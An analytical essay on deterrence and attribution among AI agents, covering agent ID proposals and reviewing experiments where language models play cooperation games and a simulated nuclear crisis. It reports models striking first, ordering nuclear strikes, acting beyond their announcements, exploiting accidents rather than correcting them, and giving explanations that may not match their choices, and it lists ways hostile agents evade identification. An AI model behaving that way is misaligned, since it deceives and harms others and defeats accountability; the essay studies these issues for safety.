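This weakens the argument that a large unseen population deters attacks. Suppose thirty unseen agents find the remains of a victim, and each has a 5 per cent chance of destroying whichever agent it decides to punish. If they all know who the striker is, they destroy it 79 per cent of the time. If each picks at random from thirty suspects, they destroy it just under 5 per cent of the time. Adding more agents doesn't help, because each one adds a suspect as well as a possible punisher. In the extended threshold, a strike was a mistake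 whatever the stranger did if thirty unseen agents knew the culprit. If they have to guess, the threshold rises only from 0.20 to 0.25.

The argument survives for witnesses that see the strike itself and can recognise the striker, since they have no need to choose among suspects.

In the model, the defender knows how many potential attackers there are. A witness that has detected only one stranger may not know this. If it thinks the stranger is alone, it will blame the stranger for any attack. But if it thinks there are equally likely to be no other agents or nine others, each as likely to attack as the stranger, the chance that the stranger is guilty is only about 55 per cent. A visible agent can therefore be blamed for attacks by hidden ones.

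### Hiding behind an aggressive neighbour

Suspicion also depends on how often each agent attacks. Suppose A and B are the two potential attackers, and the defender's evidence identifies the right one 80 per cent of the time. If they attack equally often, evidence against B is 80 per cent reliable, so a defender that needs to be 75 per cent sure will retaliate against B.

Now suppose A starts to attack three times as often as B. Some of A's many attacks look like B's, so evidence against B is now right only 57 per cent of the time, and the defender stops retaliating against B. B can then attack more often without being punished, until its rate reaches three quarters of A's and the defender is 75 per cent sure again. Baliga and colleagues show that in general in their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they may attack more.

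The effect does not lead to ever more attacks, because suspicion of an agent depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If A and B both double their attack rates, each looks as guilty as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, unlike the stag hunt.

In a network of AI agents, a single reckless agent can weaken deterrence against all the rest, even if it never communicates with them. A defender that watches only the most aggressive agent weakens deterrence further, since the others can attack unwatched. Baliga and colleagues recommend directing extra threats at the attackers most likely to be deterred, such as those whose attacks are easy to trace.

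Some attackers go further and imitate someone more likely to be suspected. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers have the most reason to imitate agents that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. Many AI agents are easy to copy, since an attacker can often rent the same model and give it the same tools.

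An agent may even attack to get someone else punished. In an earlier draft of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) briefly consider such a provocateur. With two possible attackers, adding a provocateur strengthens their results, but with three or more the effects are harder to predict.

### When better evidence leads to more attacks

Detecting more attacks can backfire on a defender. Baliga and colleagues construct an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran needs to be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates.

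At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but it never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the third that it used to miss now look Saudi. The consequences follow in steps:

1. An attack that looks Saudi used to be certainly Saudi. Now the probability is only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
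2. Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli falls from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too.
4. Israel attacks at every opportunity.

Better identification can also lead to more attacks, even with a single suspect. In another example, the United States can tell that an attack may have come from North Korea but is never certain. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the United States thinks a false alarm is more likely than it did before, so it retaliates less often. North Korea then attacks at 33 per cent of its opportunities, up from 25 per cent.

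These are constructed cases, and they require attackers to know how good the defender's evidence is. Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms and catching more attacks without confusing one attacker with another. For a computer network, this favours logs that record which agent did what over alarms that only report that something happened.

A defender that can commit in advance to a response also faces fewer attacks, although it may do best to promise less retaliation after very ambiguous evidence. A milder punishment can reduce deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it instead of the severe one. If an agent can either suspend a suspect's account for an hour or delete the suspect, attackers may expect the suspension.

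### Punishing one attacker to deter the next

A victim often gains little from hitting back once the damage is done, but it may do so anyway to discourage later attackers. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten used the example of a chain store with branches in twenty towns to show that this reasoning is hard to justify.

In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

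In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last competitor, so the chain shares there too, and so on back to the first town. The same reasoning makes honest trade break down when both sides know which round is last. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 40. If it fought the first three and deterred the rest, it would earn 85. Selten called this a paradox because he found the logic correct but said he would fight if he were running the chain.

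In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a slight doubt about the chain's character can resolve the paradox. Suppose competitors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because if it shares the market even once, everyone learns that it is ordinary and all later competitors enter.

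With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters only if it thinks a price war is less than 50 per cent likely. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, it stays out if the probability that the chain always fights is above (1/2)^*k*, where *k* is the number of competitors still to decide, including itself. For *k* = 7 this is 0.8 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance that the chain always fights is enough to keep out the first 14 of the 20 competitors. With 100 competitors, the first 94 would stay out.

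The protection weakens near the end. The fifteenth competitor enters because it faces only a 32 per cent chance of a price war. If the chain fights, the others raise their estimate of the chance that it always fights from 1 to about 3 per cent, which may keep the next competitor out.

An AI agent that expects to meet many strangers could deter attacks in the same way, unless others know it has only a few encounters left. Reputation also eases the volunteer's dilemma, because a witness that wants others to fear it has an added reason to punish an attacker itself instead of leaving it to another witness.

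### When a tough reputation fails

Reputation deters only those who learn of it. If competitors could not find out what happened in earlier towns, each would see a 1 per cent chance of a price war and enter. The chain would then have no reason to fight, because fighting would not deter later competitors. An agent on a computer network may not know about a punishment because it started up afterwards or lost its memory between sessions. If a defender deletes an attacker without leaving a public record, it protects itself from that attacker but does not deter others.

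Punishing the wrong party is worse. Suppose a defender is known to retaliate after every attack but punishes the right agent only 40 per cent of the time. With Selten's payoffs, an attacker expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 1 for staying away. A stronger reputation for toughness would not help, because attackers already believe that the defender will retaliate. The defender has to be right at least half the time to deter anyone, and more often if it might also punish agents that stay away.

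Neighbours who didn't see the original attack may also mistake the punisher for an aggressor and strike it first. In the basic stag hunt, agents strike first once they put the chance that a stranger is hostile above one third. A fierce reputation also gives others a reason to imitate an agent, so it may be blamed for attacks it didn't make.

A reputation also needs a name that others can recognise, and where pseudonyms are easy to adopt, anyone can claim to be a feared defender. For AI agents, solving these problems depends largely on whether an agent can prove who it is and whom it works for.

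### Proposals for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and information about the instance. The paper suggests that this information initially include the developer's documentation, a database of past incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it.

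Those links would help an observer tell thirty independent agents from thirty copies run by one operator. In one of the proposal's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates many sub-agents, some of them through different companies. The telephone service records each caller's ID. After victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might find them by tracing internet addresses instead, though probably more slowly.

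An ID that leads to the operator would also help deter attacks by agents that have nothing to lose. Even if the operator deletes the agent an hour after an attack, the operator can still be punished.

A stranger can rely on an ID only if the issuer is trustworthy, nobody has altered the ID on the way, the claimed issuer really issued it, and it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with alteration and false claims about the issuer. Confirming that the ID belongs to the agent is harder, because an attacker might attach a genuine ID to its own agent. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, but warn that if such a system failed, an attacker could get innocent users accused. They therefore say that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

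An ID that only the police can read does not help one agent judge another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that dealing with risks from groups of agents may require identifiers that other agents can see. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. An agent that would be safer without an ID therefore has a legitimate reason not to carry one.

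*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifiers that agents generate cryptographically, without a central registry. It also describes partial identifiers, which narrow the candidates to a group without singling out one agent. If one agent in ten shares a trait with the culprit, the trait reduces a hundred suspects to about ten. A unique identifier is better evidence that the same agent has returned, but it doesn't stop one operator from generating a hundred identifiers.

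### What exists in late 2026

Most of this is still a proposal. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026), no standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. Agents mainly use credentials designed for other purposes. An API key lets a program use a particular service, and OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that both can help trace an incident but work only within one service.

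| Means of identification | What it identifies | Status for AI agents | How a hostile agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | A network connection | In use | Connect through somebody else's machine |
| API key or OAuth token | An account or a permission at one service | In use | Steal or borrow one |
| Workload credential | A program running on an organisation's systems | Available | Run elsewhere |
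| Instance ID with links to its creator | One agent and where it came from | Proposed | Run without one |
| Self-generated cryptographic identifier | Whoever holds the matching key | Proposed | Generate a new one |

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that agents frequently work under shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. In a response to the US government, OpenID Foundation (2026) members described a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

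The main official effort is at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*) outlined a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The standards they were considering included OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. They also asked how agents could keep records that nobody can secretly change, and how to link an agent's actions to a person who authorised them.

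The plan concentrates on agents inside organisations, where administrators can control and monitor them more closely. Booth and colleagues write that the initial project will not cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later work might cover public-facing agents. The initial project therefore leaves out the agents of unknown origin for which attribution is hardest.

NIST received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. Its ten tenets cover both business and consumer uses. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It still has to produce a practice guide with working examples, and the listing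 for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned.

### Agents that carry no ID

A hostile agent can leave out any identifying information that is voluntary, such as its operator's name and its links to other agents. If its operator runs it on private hardware, no company attaches an ID to it. Even on a company's service, a user can break the links between agents by copying the text of one session into a new one. The agent cannot so easily avoid the records that others keep, such as server logs, or enter a service without the required credentials.

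Services could therefore require IDs for risky actions. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them first for large payments and contact with people. They recommend limited experiments and say agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do.

A missing ID is stronger evidence that an agent is hostile when more honest agents carry IDs. Suppose 10 of every 100 agents are hostile and none of those 10 has an ID. If only 10 per cent of honest agents carry IDs, an agent without one has an 11 per cent chance of being hostile, barely above the 10 per cent rate among all agents. If 90 per cent of honest agents carry them, the chance rises to 53 per cent. If half of the hostile agents then steal IDs, it falls to 36 per cent, and about 6 per cent of the agents with IDs are hostile.

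Widespread IDs would make meetings between agents that carry them much safer. But 53 per cent and 36 per cent are both above the level at which an agent in the basic stag hunt strikes first. Honest agents without IDs, such as those people run on their own computers, could become targets because most other honest agents had identified themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest making IDs as easy to obtain as the free certificates that websites use to prove their identity. This would leave fewer honest agents without one, but it would not identify an attacker that prefers to remain unknown.

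## How language-model agents treat unknown partners

The mathematical arguments about strangers assume that players weigh their options consistently, which an agent built on a language model may not do. Its training text includes a lot about game theory and war, and its developer has trained it to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. Kuusela and Roy's simulated civilisations were planning algorithms, so they can't show how such an agent would behave. Other researchers have had language models play against each other.

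### Simulated first contact

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CosmoAgent, a simulation in which an early OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, governs each civilisation. Each civilisation follows a doctrine of militarism, friendly cooperation or concealment. When one civilisation discovers another, its model must choose whether to express friendliness, offer cooperation, refuse cooperation or launch a war of annihilation. In one experiment, Earth spent ten rounds among three or five other civilisations, at least one of them militarist.

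Militarist civilisations attacked weaker ones, behaviour that Xue and colleagues call hard-coded. The instructions define militarism as the belief that the universe is a dark forest where "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", and a second program rejects decisions that don't fit the doctrine. The attacks therefore show that the models followed instructions, and give almost no evidence of how much the risk of being struck influenced them. Xue and colleagues still took the attacks as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against announcing Earth's presence.

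The concealed civilisations were told that hiding was the safest strategy, but some watched their neighbours for a while and then made friendly approaches to those that seemed weak, peaceful or equally reclusive. Xue and colleagues give an example of this but don't report how often it happened.

Another experiment tested the effect of delaying news of other civilisations. With GPT-4, the delay changed 62 per cent of the decisions that militarist civilisations made about their neighbours and 21 per cent of those that peaceful civilisations made. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 37 and 9 per cent. Language models often answer the same question differently, so these figures mean little unless we know how many decisions would change between two identical runs.

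The instructions also warned that a war of annihilation would expose the aggressor to the entire galaxy and might bring collective retaliation. This is the deterrent that Korhonen and Dam describe. Since every civilisation received the warning, the simulation can't show whether it deterred any of them.

### When the partner may not come back

Repeated games give clearer results, because theory predicts what a calculating player would do. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) was an early study of how language models play them. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) lists it among several studies that found systematic biases in when models cooperate, and these biases differ between models.

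For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier trading example. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. Honesty can be stable if that chance is at most 50 per cent, so a calculating player might cooperate when it is 10 or 25 per cent but should cheat when it is 75 per cent.

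| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini did roughly what the theory recommends. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when its partner was least likely to return.

The last row is the most relevant to strangers. When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match averages 1.33 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves are first moves against a partner with no history. GPT-4o mini cooperated with nearly all of these partners, while Gemini defected against nearly all of them. So an agent that meets a stranger it is unlikely to meet again can't predict the stranger's behaviour from the payoffs alone.

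Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Players with above-average scores multiplied from one phase to the next. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out after two of the five phases, so GPT-4o mini's 96 per cent comes from only about 120 decisions.

Another tournament pitted Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku against each other, a statistical algorithm and a player that moved at random. When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, all three language models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini became more cooperative because it was playing other sophisticated players. But the models received only the history of each match and no description of the opponent, so a simpler explanation may be that Gemini retaliated less often because its opponents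 defected less often.

### When the partner is supposedly a copy

Both SERS and evidential decision theory imply that an agent has more reason to cooperate with a partner that will choose as it does. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether a partner's name affects how much a model trusts that partner.

In their game, each player receives 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decides how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point in the pool returns only 0.8 to the player that contributed it, so a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points a round instead of 10. An agent would therefore contribute everything if it were certain that its partner would match its choice.

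Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to put the common good first and others to maximise their own points. Each combination of instructions ran for 100 games. The table shows the average change in a model's contribution, in points per round, when it was told it was playing itself.

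| Model | Both told to be cooperative: first version | Same, reworded version | Both told to be selfish: first version | Same, reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, selfish models became more generous towards a supposed copy, as the theories suggest, but cooperative models became less generous. In the second version, the effects mostly shrank, and some reversed. The second version changed the wording and dropped both the reminders of the partner's identity and the request for reasons, so it is unclear which change was responsible. When neither model had a stated goal, the partner's name changed the average contribution by about half a point or less in both versions.

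The false claim of identity also raised suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes complained about the reminders, and in one game it counted them up to the seventh.

Long and Teplica then put four real copies of the same model in one game and ran each version 50 times. Cooperative Claudes gave up to about 2.5 points more when they knew the others were copies, whereas in pairs they had given slightly less to supposed copies. Selfish Qwens also gave up to 2.5 points more, but selfish Llamas gave less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

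These results give an agent little reason to expect cooperation from a copy of itself. The models rarely mentioned that they were playing themselves, although a few noted that both players had similar reasoning abilities. How a model reasons may matter as much as who it believes its partner is. Long and Teplica report that in a similar game run by Piedrahita and colleagues, models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed nothing, while simpler models mostly cooperated.

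### Reputation over generations

Community enforcement requires agents to treat a partner according to how it has treated others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let language models do this in a game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the agents are paired at random, and one member of each pair, the donor, may give some of its units to the other, the recipient, which receives twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor sees the recipient's name, its resources and information about its reputation. After the game, the best-performing half of the agents survive. New agents replace the rest and write their own strategies with advice from the survivors.

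Generosity is risky here because each unit an agent gives away adds two to a competitor for survival, so the agent falls three units behind. It benefits only if its generosity leads others to give to it later.

According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

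Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not explain these trends. If new agents tend to write slightly more generous strategies than the survivors recommend, giving will increase even when the survivors are chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* addresses this problem by adding a version of its own experiment without selection.

Even if selection was responsible, a rise in giving wouldn't prove that the agents used the reputations. Researchers could check by hiding the records in some games or swapping them between agents. The donors had an easier task than an agent on an open network because the experiment supplied the records.

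### Fear and threats in a nuclear crisis

In Payne's simulation, two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both announce an intention and then choose one of thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action need not match the announced intention, and neither model sees the other's choice in advance. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

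In one scenario, each side receives intelligence that the other may launch within hours, and its instructions add that the side that strikes first will probably survive while the side that hesitates faces annihilation. The instructions contain most of the argument for a first strike, but the models still reacted differently. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their original positions because its intelligence had significant gaps. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, the only time any model deliberately chose that option. These are single games, but they suggest that the same warning can lead one agent to strike and another to hold back.

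Threats had little visible effect. Payne counted 285 of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 27 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, so the figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model. After a tactical nuclear strike, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent by another. Testing whether threats work would require comparing these figures with how often opponents de-escalate when nobody has threatened them. Even that comparison could mislead, because leaders tend to make threats when a crisis is already getting worse.

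The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. If both sides showed restraint, neither gained anything. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but the rules encouraged escalation, so this is weak evidence about agents that would both prefer peace.

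In some of the scenarios, onlookers punish weakness instead of aggression. In one, allies will defect if they see the leader back down. In another, a Claude playing against a copy of itself wrote that if it retreated, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and ordered multiple nuclear strikes. An agent may therefore strike because it is being watched, if it expects the onlookers to exploit weakness.

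That game between two Claudes ended after seven turns. Payne suggests that they escalated quickly because each found the other's threats credible. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible and went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The pairs also played different scenarios, so the games reveal little about trust between copies.

Deadlines seemed to matter more. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns. Gemini expected the restraint to continue and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios used with them. But if deadlines do have this effect,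 a long record of restraint may be a poor guide to what an agent will do when time is running out.

Claude's record was also misleading, because testing it with small deals would not have shown how it acted at higher stakes. Its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but when it took mid-level actions, in the range where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

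When a simulated accident happened, only the side that had it knew, and that side could clear up the misunderstanding by telling the other. Some models preferred to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure the territory it had gained. Agents that exchange receipts about their actions, as suggested earlier, may have similar reasons not to correct a mistake.

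### Do the stated reasons explain the choices?

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 explanations from their models and argue that this reasoning helped determine the moves. The explanations often cover how long the match is likely to last and what kind of opponent the model faces, and they differ between models in ways that fit how each one plays. Long and Teplica are more cautious, citing findings that models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their decisions.

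Payne found evidence on both sides. Claude wrote that it would threaten to destroy cities but not do it, and it kept to that limit in every game. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse but still chose restraint.

An agent's explanation may also be sincere but wrong. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches, Gemini justified cheating by noting that its opponent had cheated twice in three rounds. The opponent was a simple program that starts honestly and cheats only in response to cheating, so Gemini had provoked it. In CosmoAgent, a militarist civilisation wrote that its military strength had fallen to zero, planned to rebuild it by multiplying it by 2.5, and declared war on Earth. The plan would have left its strength at zero, and the rules required an attacker to be at least twice as strong as its target.

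Models may also recognise a game from their training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to prevent memorised answers by varying the length of matches and including unfamiliar opponents. They point out that the models played differently even though they had probably read the same literature. But two models can recognise the same game and draw different lessons from it. Cheating when the game is nearly certain to end is the standard textbook answer, so Gemini's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show what it would do on a real server, where nobody provides a table of payoffs.

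What a model says can also come from its instructions. On the first turn of one of Payne's games, before anyone had moved, a model referred to its "unpredictable reputation", which it could only have got from its briefing. Payne replies that different models behaved very differently with the same briefings, and kept their styles when they changed sides. So the briefings didn't determine the outcome, but they may still have influenced every model. Payne also describes the models' reasoning about their opponents' beliefs as spontaneous, although they were asked on every turn how well the opponent could predict them.

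### An experiment with unseen agents

None of these experiments showed an agent a single stranger and varied how many others the sighting implied. CosmoAgent used groups of different sizes, but its instructions to each civilisation covered only the other civilisations it had already discovered. Jebari and Asker's argument therefore remains untested on language models.

A test could use the network example from the discussion of how many agents one sighting implies. A language model managing some servers finds one unfamiliar agent. It learns that nine in ten networks average about one such agent and the rest average about a hundred. Half of all strangers attack, and strikes succeed 80 per cent of the time. Each other agent has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a strike and destroying the striker, but leaves everyone else alone.

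The researchers would then vary how thoroughly the model had searched, to test whether it inferred many unseen agents from one sighting. If it had checked the whole network and found only the stranger, it should strike. If the search had only a 1 per cent chance of finding each agent, a model that made the inference should hold back, while one that kept its original beliefs about the network would still strike.

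Further versions could separate the inference from other reasons for restraint.

| What the model knows about other agents | Threshold for striking | Best choice when the stranger attacks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| It searched everywhere and there are none | 0.20 | Strike |
| It searched poorly, and any others punish strikes | Never strike | Hold back |
| It searched poorly, and any others cannot see strikes | 0.20 | Strike |
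| It searched poorly, and any others are copies of the stranger that act as one | About 0.25 | Strike |
| There are exactly thirty, and they punish strikes | Never strike | Hold back |

A model that held back in the last case but attacked in the second would be deterred by witnesses without having inferred that they exist. If a model held back in all five cases, it might have a general tendency not to attack.

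These versions test the fear of punishment, whereas Jebari and Asker argue that a history without attacks among many neighbours makes an attack by the stranger less likely. To test this argument, the researchers would replace the stranger's stated chance of attacking with a statement that agents on the network have long known about one another and have never attacked. They would then ask the model how likely the stranger is to attack. If the models' estimates reflect the argument, they should fall as the implied number of unseen agents rises. The researchers should ask this in separate runs, so that the question doesn't affect the decision to strike.

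About 90 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in strikes from 50 to 30 per cent. But if every run used the same instructions, the results would show only how a model reacts to those instructions, and Long and Teplica's results changed sharply between two versions of the same game. Spreading the runs over twenty or more wordings would be better, with some set in unfamiliar situations and none using phrases such as "dark forest".

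The most realistic version would use working agents on a test network, where a strike means shutting down another agent's processes. Researchers could give the resident agent a complete list of what is running and the newcomer only a partial search, to test whether the newcomer's fear of witnesses is any protection against a resident that knows there are none. They would have to isolate the network carefully, since the July attack on Hugging Face also began as an internal test.
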